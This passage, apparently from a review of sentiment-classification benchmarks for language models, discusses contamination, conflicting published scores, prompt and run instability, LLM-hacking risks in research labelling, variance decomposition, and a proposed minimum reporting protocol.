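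### Whether the rival trained on the dataset

T5 and BERT had trained on SST-2's own training sentences, and an instruction-tuned model may have had a similar advantage even if a paper lists it as zero-shot. Zhang and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, an instruction-tuned model with 20 billion parameters. It scored 97.4% on IMDB, 98.2% on two-label Yelp and 96.4% on SST-2, beating the fully trained T5 on all three. On tweets it scored 47.4%, two points above the score from always choosing the most common label, while ChatGPT scored 69.4%. Flan-UL2's tuning data probably included the review datasets or closely related ones.

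Some prompted systems also rely on labelled data. *Text Classification via Large Language Models* (2023) reports 97.39% on SST-2 for a method that asks GPT-3.5 to list clues in the text and reason from them before choosing a label. According to *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (2022, later revised), the method's best variant uses RoBERTa to select 16 examples and takes a majority vote over several runs. A table might list both this system and a single zero-shot prompt as GPT-3.5, although this system is much more elaborate.

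Researchers can also make their own model look better by testing its rival badly. Stoltz and colleagues describe a check of seven papers in which further training had apparently improved language models' reasoning. It showed that the papers' scores for the original models were well below those reported elsewhere. Poor prompts or faulty answer extraction can produce such low scores without any intent to mislead.

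### A gap of 28 points on tweets

The largest disagreement concerns the SemEval-2017 tweets. *SentimentGPT* (Kheiri and Karimi, 2023) reports 97.3% accuracy for GPT-3.5 Turbo on all 12,284 test tweets. Zhang and colleagues report a score of 69.4% for the same model family on 500 of those tweets. The margin of error for the smaller sample is about four points.

Kheiri and Karimi asked the model for a score of 0, 1 or 2 instead of a word, ran each prediction three times and kept the most frequent answer. At temperature zero, this vote should change few labels. Contamination is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since both teams tested GPT-3.5 Turbo.

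GPT-3.5 could also answer "mixed", and Kheiri and Karimi don't explain how those answers affected the score. Leaving them out would raise a score of 69.4% to 97.3% only if about 29% of the tweets got that answer and all of those were errors.

The published accuracy and recall are also hard to reconcile. An accuracy of 97.3% leaves about 329 misclassified tweets. Recall averaged over the three classes would be lowest if all of these were positive tweets, the smallest class, and even then it would be 95.4%. The paper reports a recall of 92.0%, so that figure must describe something else, such as recall for a single class.

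All seven of Kheiri and Karimi's GPT-based systems beat the best earlier result they list, 72.0%, by at least 11 points. One of the seven was a conventional classifier that used GPT only to turn tweets into numbers. The large margin is therefore more likely to come from something the systems shared, such as the test data or the scoring, than from the prompt. Until the margin is explained, GPT-3.5's score of 97.3% should not count as evidence that it had nearly solved the task.

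### Prompted models against trained ones

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of that period, covering 13 tasks and 26 datasets. They gave four large models the same simple prompt style and trained T5-large, with 770 million parameters, separately on each dataset. The table shows average scores, which mix accuracy and F1.

| Kind of task | Datasets | ChatGPT, zero-shot | Flan-UL2, zero-shot | T5-large, fully trained |
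|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification | 9 | 78.2 | 77.3 | 80.7 |
| Related judgements, such as irony and hate speech | 7 | 62.6 | 68.3 | 73.1 |
| Extracting aspects and the opinions about them | 10 | 37.1 | 0.0 | 61.1 |

The result depended on how much labelled data T5 received. With one SST-2 example per class, ChatGPT scored 94.9% and T5 scored 59.3%. With ten per class, T5 scored higher, at 94.6% to ChatGPT's 90.9%. But on most of the datasets, the large models did better than T5 when both had only a few examples, so Zhang and colleagues recommend large models to users with little labelled data.

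These scores are now out of date. In the 2026 tests described earlier, prompted models came close to fine-tuned encoders on emotion labels, tied with one at classifying Nepali sentences with three labels, and did better in another language with few digital resources. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* still ranks few-shot language models below small fine-tuned ones.

These findings can all be right, because an encoder's lead can depend on whether it was trained on the benchmark itself, as it did in Bisharat and Hean's tests on financial news.

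### One set of prompts for every model

Zhang and colleagues complained that each study uses its own prompts, so readers can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the model or the wording. Giving every model the same prompt doesn't fully solve this, because the wording may suit one model better than another.

The proposed benchmark SentiEval has ten prompts for each task, five written by GPT-4 and five by the researchers. Each test item is randomly assigned one of the ten prompts and has a 50% chance of also getting worked examples. The assignments stay fixed so that later studies can use identical inputs. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference label exactly.

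On sentiment classification, the four models ranked in the same order on SentiEval as with the original prompts, but the gaps between them changed. ChatGPT's lead over Flan-UL2 grew from 0.9 points to 9.6 (72.7% against 63.1%). On the group of tasks that includes irony and hate speech detection, text-davinci-003 went from slightly ahead of ChatGPT to 19 points behind, although the change of metric may explain part of that shift.

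SentiEval makes studies easier to compare and prevents one badly chosen prompt from ruining a model's score. But scoring by exact match measures two abilities at once, recognising sentiment and answering in the required form. Each item has only one prompt, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would label the same text differently with a different prompt. SentiEval reuses existing datasets, so their label errors and any contamination remain.

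### How labelling choices change research conclusions

Social scientists often label texts to compare groups, for example to find out whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing than another's. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. They call such errors LLM hacking, even when they are accidental, by analogy with p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

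In one study, researchers collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 labelling tasks, including sentiment analysis, drawn from 21 datasets. They used five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether the share of a label differed significantly between two groups of texts. They ran each test once with human labels and once with each set of model labels, and treated the human result as correct.

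GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed none in 32% of cases and a difference in the wrong direction in another 4%. The average error rate across the two kinds of case, weighted equally, is 31%. The smallest models' labels gave the wrong result about 50% of the time, compared with 53% for random labels.

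On one task, some labels led to the wrong conclusion half of the time even though their F1 score was 0.93. A model that makes few mistakes can still distort a comparison if most of those mistakes fall in one group. Wrong conclusions were most common when the result was close to the significance threshold, where the false positive rate approached 70%. A second group of human annotators would probably overturn some of those borderline results too, so not all of the 31% is due to the language models.

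A dishonest researcher could do much more damage by choosing among combinations of model and prompt. In 94% of the cases with no real difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference. In 68% of the cases with a real difference, at least one combination reversed its direction. The 94% figure is less surprising given that there were at least 90 combinations to try, since 90 independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. But even with only the seven best models, a researcher could still find a false positive in 70% of cases.

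Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt before seeing the results and publishing every combination tried. They also found that using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% for model labels without statistical correction, though a sample that small misses many real differences. With 1,000 human labels, the overall error rate was about 20%, lower than for any method that used a language model. Few researchers seem to take such precautions. Of 85 papers that recommended language models for labelling, 48 did not address validation.

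### Which gaps survive

Large differences in ability appear whichever of these choices are made. In Baumann and colleagues' study, the error rate for Llama models, averaged over all tasks and prompts, fell from 50% with one billion parameters to 32% with 70 billion. Larger models did better than smaller ones in every model family, except in one case where the smaller model led by 0.3 points. On sentiment classification, ChatGPT came first and Flan-T5 last with both the original prompts and SentiEval's. A buyer choosing between a very small model and a leading one can probably trust any competent comparison.

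A large gap between two scores does not by itself show that one model is better. Two tests of the same model family on tweets differed by 28 points, and H2O scored zero because of the form of its answers. A large gap is more convincing when both scores come from the same study, nearly all the answers contain a usable label, and neither model had an undisclosed advantage from training on the dataset.

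When scores differ by a few points, the evaluation protocol matters as much as the model. The two published scores for text-davinci-003 on SST-2 differ by four points, which is more than most of the gaps between the leading systems on that test.

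## What a stability-aware metric would have to measure

A stability-aware metric would need separate numbers for how often a model's label is right and how often it changes when only the run or the wording of the prompt changes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues proposed that sentiment benchmarks include "confidence scores based on entropy and stability indices", but their proposal has no formula for either. Entropy could be calculated from the probabilities a model gives the labels in one run, from its labels over many runs, or from its labels over many prompts, and the results can differ widely for the same text. The proposal also doesn't specify how many runs to use, how much variation is too much, or whether a stable model should rank above a less stable one that is right more often.

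Other researchers have defined measures that fill most of these gaps.

### Ways to measure changing labels

The strictest measure is the total agreement rate, which Atil and colleagues define as the share of test items on which all N runs agree. They calculate it for both the raw output and the extracted answer. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as different raw outputs but as the same extracted answer, so a model can get every question right in every run and still have a raw agreement rate of zero. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) ran 500 pairs of questions and texts 50 times each. The output strings differed about 1% to 7% of the time, but more than 99% of the outputs were equivalent in meaning, according to a language model that compared them. For sentiment classification, the rate to report is the agreement of the extracted labels.

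Total agreement falls as the number of runs grows. If a model gives label k to a text with probability p_k, the chance that N independent runs all agree is Σ p_k^N. Suppose a model labels a review positive 95% of the time and negative 5% of the time. Two runs agree 90.5% of the time, while five runs all agree 77% of the time, ten runs 60% and fifty runs 8%. A total agreement rate over three runs therefore can't be compared with one over fifty. The average agreement between pairs of runs avoids this problem, because its expected value is Σ p_k² however many runs there are.

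Agreement coefficients can measure agreement between runs or prompts as well as between people. In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024) treat each run, or each wording of the prompt, as a separate annotator and calculate Krippendorff's alpha, 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. They had GPT-3.5 repeat each of 12 labelling tasks 30 times with one prompt, then try many paraphrases of it. Two of the tasks were to label the tone of New York Times articles as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement between runs of the same prompt was high on most tasks, but on both news-tone tasks agreement between paraphrases soon fell below 0.8 or swung widely, even when the paraphrases stayed fairly close to the original.

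A coefficient can look poor when one label is very common. If two runs agree on 97% of tweets and each labels 95% of them neutral and 5% negative, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is only 0.68. If every run labels every tweet neutral, kappa can't be calculated because its numerator and denominator are both zero. Testers should report the percentage agreement beside the coefficient.

Entropy shows which texts get different labels when the prompt is reworded. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's sensitivity on a text as −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln C, where p_k is the average probability of label k over many rewordings of the prompt and C is the number of labels. Sensitivity is 0 if every wording gives the same label and 1 if all labels are equally likely. If 24 of 30 wordings give "neutral" and 6 give "negative" on a three-label test, it is 0.46. The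 measure needs no reference labels, so a company can calculate it on its own unlabelled messages.

Errica and colleagues pair sensitivity with "consistency", which does need reference labels. It compares how a model labels two texts of the same class, as 1 − ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|, where p_k and q_k are the shares of prompt wordings under which the model gives each text label k. Suppose the model labels one positive review "positive" under 90% of the wordings and "neutral" under the rest, while another review is split evenly between the two labels. Their consistency is 0.6. If sensitivity and consistency are both high, rewording the prompt causes similar mistakes throughout the class, and a better prompt may fix them. If sensitivity is high but consistency is low, the model itself may be the problem.

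Entropy estimated from a few runs is usually too low. If a model labels a review positive 95% of the time, five runs will all agree in 77% of cases, giving an estimated entropy of zero.

Entropy also ignores the order of the labels. A tweet labelled positive in half the runs and neutral in the other half has the same entropy as one split evenly between positive and negative, but the second is much worse for someone looking for complaints. The polarity flip rate is the chance that one run labels a text positive and another labels it negative. For a single text, this is 2 × p_positive × p_negative, which gives 0 for the first tweet and 50% for the second. The rate for a test is the average over its texts. Testers can compare it with the rate for people, such as the 3.4% of English tweets to which two annotators gave opposite labels.

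The simplest way to summarize scores across prompt wordings is to report their mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. The gap between the minimum and maximum tends to widen as testers try more wordings, so it means little unless they also report how many they tried.

### A perfectly stable model against a better one

Suppose two models label 100 texts as positive or negative. Model A is always right on 90 of them and always wrong on the other 10. Model B is always right on 80 and has a 60% chance of being right on each of the other 20, independently in each run.

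| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 90% | 92% |
| Standard deviation of one run's accuracy | 0 | 2.2 points |
| Average agreement between two runs | 100% | 90.4% |
| Total agreement over five runs | 100% | 82% |
| Average entropy, from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Polarity flips between two runs | 0 | 9.6% |
| Texts labelled correctly in all five runs | 90% | 82% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote over five runs | 90% | 93.7% |

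Model A does better on every stability measure, but Model B is right more often. If a tester ran each model once, B would score below A about 13% of the time and tie with it another 12%.

An obvious single index is accuracy multiplied by total agreement, which gives A 0.90 and B 0.75. That ranking suits a user who needs every run to be right, since only 82 of B's labels are correct in all five runs. It misleads anyone who will label each text once and wants as few errors as possible.

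Combining runs changes the comparison again. Averaging the scores of five runs leaves B at 92% but cuts the standard deviation to 1.0 point. Taking the majority label for each text changes the labels themselves and raises B's average to 93.7%, because a label that is right in 60% of single runs is right 68% of the time after a five-run vote. The chance that B scores below A on these texts then drops to about 3%. Voting doesn't change A's score, because A makes the same ten mistakes in every run. With voting, B is clearly the better model despite being less stable, but it needs five times as many runs per text.

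Voting helps B only because its unstable labels are right more often than wrong. If B were right 40% of the time on those 20 texts, its mean accuracy would be 88% and voting would lower it to 86.3%. A tester has to compare the votes with reference labels to find out which case applies.

### Errors that repetition can't reveal

A stability-aware metric also has to measure accuracy, because a program that labels every text neutral is perfectly stable, and real models repeat many of their mistakes. In the ten-run test described earlier, Pinhanez and colleagues also recorded whether the consistent answers were right. When a model's answers varied, they counted it as right if the correct answer was among the most frequent ones.

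| Model on exam questions | Temperature | Consistent, right | Inconsistent, right | Inconsistent, wrong | Consistent, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80% | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 58% | 7% | 14% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 43% | 21% | 29% | 7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.3 | 41% | 8% | 18% | 33% |

Nearly all of the largest model's errors were consistent, so running it again would have revealed almost none of them. For the smaller Llama model, consistency was a better guide to correctness at the higher temperature, with 86% of its consistent answers right at a temperature of 1, compared with 73% at 0.3. But a user who accepted only consistent answers at a temperature of 1 would have had no answer to half of the questions.

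Low sensitivity to the prompt is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. Errica and colleagues tested Llama 3 with a simple prompt. When it sorted questions by type, its sensitivity was 0.13 and its F1 score was 0.85. When it sorted scientific papers into seven fields, its sensitivity was lower, at 0.04, but so was its F1 score, at 0.63.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem if they share a bias. Kishore (2026) demonstrates this with simulated data in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models to rate how appropriate learners' written requests are. Three simulated models rated 120 requests under four wordings of the instructions. Their combined ratings met all the usual standards for agreement with human raters. Yet Kishore had built in a preference for longer answers, which only a separate check of the ratings against length revealed. In a sentiment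 test, several models could agree with one another because they all read sarcastic praise literally.

### What more runs can't reduce

A score varies because a tester could have chosen other texts, worded the prompt differently or run the model again. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for separating these sources. For one model at one temperature, it simplifies to

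variance of the score = T/N + P/V + I/(N × V) + E/(N × V × R).

N is the number of texts, V the number of prompt wordings and R the number of runs per wording. T is the variance between texts, which arises because some are harder than others. P is the variance between the average scores that different wordings would give. I measures how much a change of wording makes some texts harder and others easier. E is the variance between runs on the same text and prompt.

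More runs reduce only the last term, since R appears nowhere else. More texts reduce every term except P/V, so if a tester labels a million texts with a single prompt, the result still includes all of P.

The table applies this to an invented model with an accuracy of about 90%. T is 0.07, and I and E are each 0.01. P is 0.0001, which corresponds to a standard deviation of one point between wordings. This standard deviation is somewhat larger than the one Messing found on MMLU's exam questions, where four wordings gave scores from 83.9% to 85.3%.

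| Texts | Wordings | Runs | Model calls | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.38 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.35 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 1.04 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.91 points |

Running one prompt wording ten times takes nine thousand extra calls and barely changes the standard error. Using ten different wordings once each takes the same number of calls but reduces the standard error by a third. It also requires no new labelled texts, which are often the most expensive part of a test.

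In Messing's experiment on MMLU, asking each question three times with one prompt gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as dividing the same number of calls among more questions and wordings. In Kishore's simulation, five runs with one model and prompt raised the reliability of the ratings from 0.74 to 0.78, on a scale where 1 means that prompts, models and runs add no error. Using two models with two wordings each raised it to 0.88 with only four calls per text.

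In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems, at a temperature of 0.3, to measure how much repetition could help. About 80% of the time, a model either passed a problem in all five runs or failed it in all five. An unlimited number of runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% for the most variable one.

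They also warn against pooling the runs. Five runs on 99 problems give 495 results, but the results are not independent, because a hard problem is hard in every run. Treating them as independent made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for predicting results on new problems.

A similar limit applies to sentiment labels. In the 50-day test of GPT-4o-mini described earlier, fewer than 2.5% of labels differed between two runs. If 2.5% of labels change for a two-label model with 95% accuracy, E is 0.0125, out of a total variance of 0.0475. Removing all of E would narrow the interval by about 14%.

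### When repetition does help

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that averaging over several runs can greatly improve a test. This is because Wang uses paired comparisons, which cancel most of the variation between questions but leave the variation between runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the tester treated their scores as separate samples. A paired comparison reduced this to 8 points, and averaging over runs as well reduced it to between 2 and 4.

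Wang's tests include mathematics and programming, where models write long answers that vary more than a single label does. For sentiment, the benefit of repeated runs depends on how similar the two models are. Suppose each model changes 2.5% of its labels between runs, and in a single run exactly one of them is right on 10% of the texts. Variation between runs then accounts for a quarter of the variance of the difference, and removing it narrows the interval by 13%. If exactly one is right on only 5% of the texts, variation between runs accounts for half of the variance, and removing it narrows the interval by 29%. Repetition is therefore most useful for choosing between two versions of nearly the same model.

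*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation between runs, unless the tester wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature. At zero, the model always gives its most probable label, even if that label is only slightly more probable than the others, so the variance between runs disappears but the variance between texts grows. In Miller's example, the probability of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the questions. At a temperature of 1, averaging many runs would reduce the variance by two thirds. At zero, the variance is as large as for a single run at a temperature of 1, and additional runs don't reduce it.

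Most users label texts at or near temperature zero, and a test should use the setting they use. Miller's warning applies to a tester who changes the temperature only to make the results look more precise.

When the answer is a single token and the company provides token probabilities, Miller recommends scoring the probability of the correct label instead of a sampled answer. Each of Model B's 20 uncertain texts would then score 0.6, so one pass would give the model's expected accuracy of 92% with no variation from sampling.

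### The chance that two models swap places

A buyer choosing between two models mainly needs to know how likely another test is to reverse their order. Zhou and colleagues estimate this by resampling. They draw a new set of problems at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and use the same set for every model. They then draw runs at random within each problem and recompute the scores. The share of these resamples in which one model beats another estimates the probability that it would win again.

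In a ranking of 16 models, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighboring models could not be separated at the usual 95% confidence level. GPT-4.1 and its cheaper version, GPT-4.1-mini, kept their order in only 57% of resamples, close to the 50% expected by chance.

How often Model B scores below Model A depends on whether the texts are fixed. On the same 100 texts, B scores lower in 13% of runs. If the buyer instead tests both models on 100 new texts of the same kind, and all of A's mistakes are on the type of text that B labels inconsistently from run to run, B would score lower about 21% of the time. The first figure applies to a historian labelling one closed archive, and the second to a company that receives new messages every day.

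### Should a model be stable when readers are divided?

Pinhanez and colleagues defend stability partly on grounds of fairness. They note that in many countries, giving customers different answers to identical questions counts as deception or discrimination. If two customers send a company the same message and the company labels only one copy a complaint, the other customer has been treated worse for no reason, whether or not readers would agree on the label. Stability also matters to a company that tracks its customers' mood, because it needs to know that a change in the figures came from the customers.

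However, a fixed label can suggest a certainty that readers don't share. For the tweet that 60% of readers call neutral and 40% call positive, a model that outputs "neutral" in every run is perfectly stable. A model that outputs "neutral" in 60% of runs and "positive" in the rest matches the readers' split, but the chance that ten of its runs all agree is under 1%. A benchmark that rewarded stability on such texts would push developers towards models that hide the disagreement among readers.

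Unstable labels can also be informative. Barrie and colleagues list vague instructions, difficult texts, poorly defined categories and weak models among the causes of low stability. They advise researchers to look into these causes before paying people to check the labels.

Instability would be easier to tolerate if models' labels changed on the same texts that readers disagree about. The evidence described earlier suggests that the overlap is weak, so a user can't assume that people would disagree about a text whose label changes between runs, or agree about one whose label stays the same.

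A model that returns probabilities can be stable and still show that readers may disagree about a message. For example, it might report 60% neutral and 40% positive in every run. If the user applies a fixed rule for turning those probabilities into labels, identical messages will get the same label. Testers should measure how much the reported probabilities change between runs, and not count an even split as instability.

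If a model returns only a label, testers can report its stability separately for texts the annotators agreed on and texts they disagreed on. Changing labels are plainly a fault where the annotators agreed. Where the annotators disagreed, changing labels are a serious fault in a system that decides how to treat individual customers, but may matter little for estimating the overall share of positive tweets.

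### A minimum report and its cost

The number of runs needed depends on their purpose. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three because a test with a single run can't separate run-to-run variation from other sources of error. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs are enough to estimate how much of the variance comes from the runs. Kishore recommends six to ten prompt wordings, because a variance estimate based on only a few is very imprecise.

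The table describes a compromise that needs fewer calls, in which the tester uses five wordings and runs the first one three times. The table is based on 1,000 labelled texts, with one text per call.

| What to report | Where it comes from | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and macro-F1: mean, standard deviation, lowest and highest over five wordings | One pass with each wording | 5,000 |
| Average agreement between runs, with the temperature and model version | Two more passes with the first wording | 2,000 |
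| Average agreement between wordings | The same answers | 0 |
| Polarity flips between runs and between wordings | The same answers | 0 |
| Share of texts labelled wrongly in every run | The same answers | 0 |
| Agreement between runs for each class, and for texts that divided the annotators | The same answers and the annotators' individual labels | 0 |
| Share of answers with no usable label | The same answers | 0 |
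| Difference between each pair of models, its 95% interval and the chance that they swap places | Resampling the same answers | 0 |

That makes 7,000 calls per model, seven times as many as an ordinary test. The cost is often small. Barrie and colleagues put the cost of their full set of GPT-3.5 analyses at about $158, in a study that produced about 3.1 million labels. At that rate, 7,000 calls would cost about 36 cents. With a model that costs a hundred times as much per label, they would cost about $36, and a model that reasons at length before each answer could cost far more.

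A tester with less money can make one pass over all 1,000 texts and the other six over a random 300, for a total of 2,800 calls. If two runs agree on 97.5% of labels, 300 texts are enough to measure their agreement to within about two points. But 300 is too few to measure polarity flips well, since these may occur on only one or two texts in a hundred.

The prompt wordings must all ask for the same thing. Kishore suggests having two experts confirm this before the test, and points out that a paraphrase that adds a criterion creates a different test. Asking for "the sentiment the writer expresses" and asking "how an investor would see this news" are different tasks, so a change of label between them does not measure stability.

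*An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026), a study of software maintenance, already reports much of this. Six models sorted 428 problem reports into three classes: faults in a project's own code, faults caused by something outside it, and reports that did not describe a fault. Each model classified every report three times with each of three prompts, at a temperature of 0.2, for a total of 23,112 outputs.

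All three runs gave the same label to 81.5% to 97.2% of the reports, depending on the model and prompt, and Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.80 to 0.96. At least two runs agreed on nearly every report, so a majority vote almost always produced a label. Gupta and colleagues used Cochran's Q to test whether the share of correct labels differed between runs and found no significant differences. In the least stable combination of model and prompt, almost a fifth of the reports changed class at least once without a detectable effect on accuracy.

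Changing the prompt had a larger effect. For Gemini 3 Flash, removing one rule from the instructions raised macro-F1 from 0.65 to 0.77. The rule affected how the model should classify some reports, so removing it did more than paraphrase the instructions.

The results for each class show why an overall agreement rate is not enough. On average, all three runs agreed on 94% of the faults in a project's own code but on only 80% of the faults with an outside cause. Reports of faults with an outside cause made up a quarter of the dataset, and the models misclassified about half of them. A sentiment test would need the same check on the class the user most needs to find, such as complaints.
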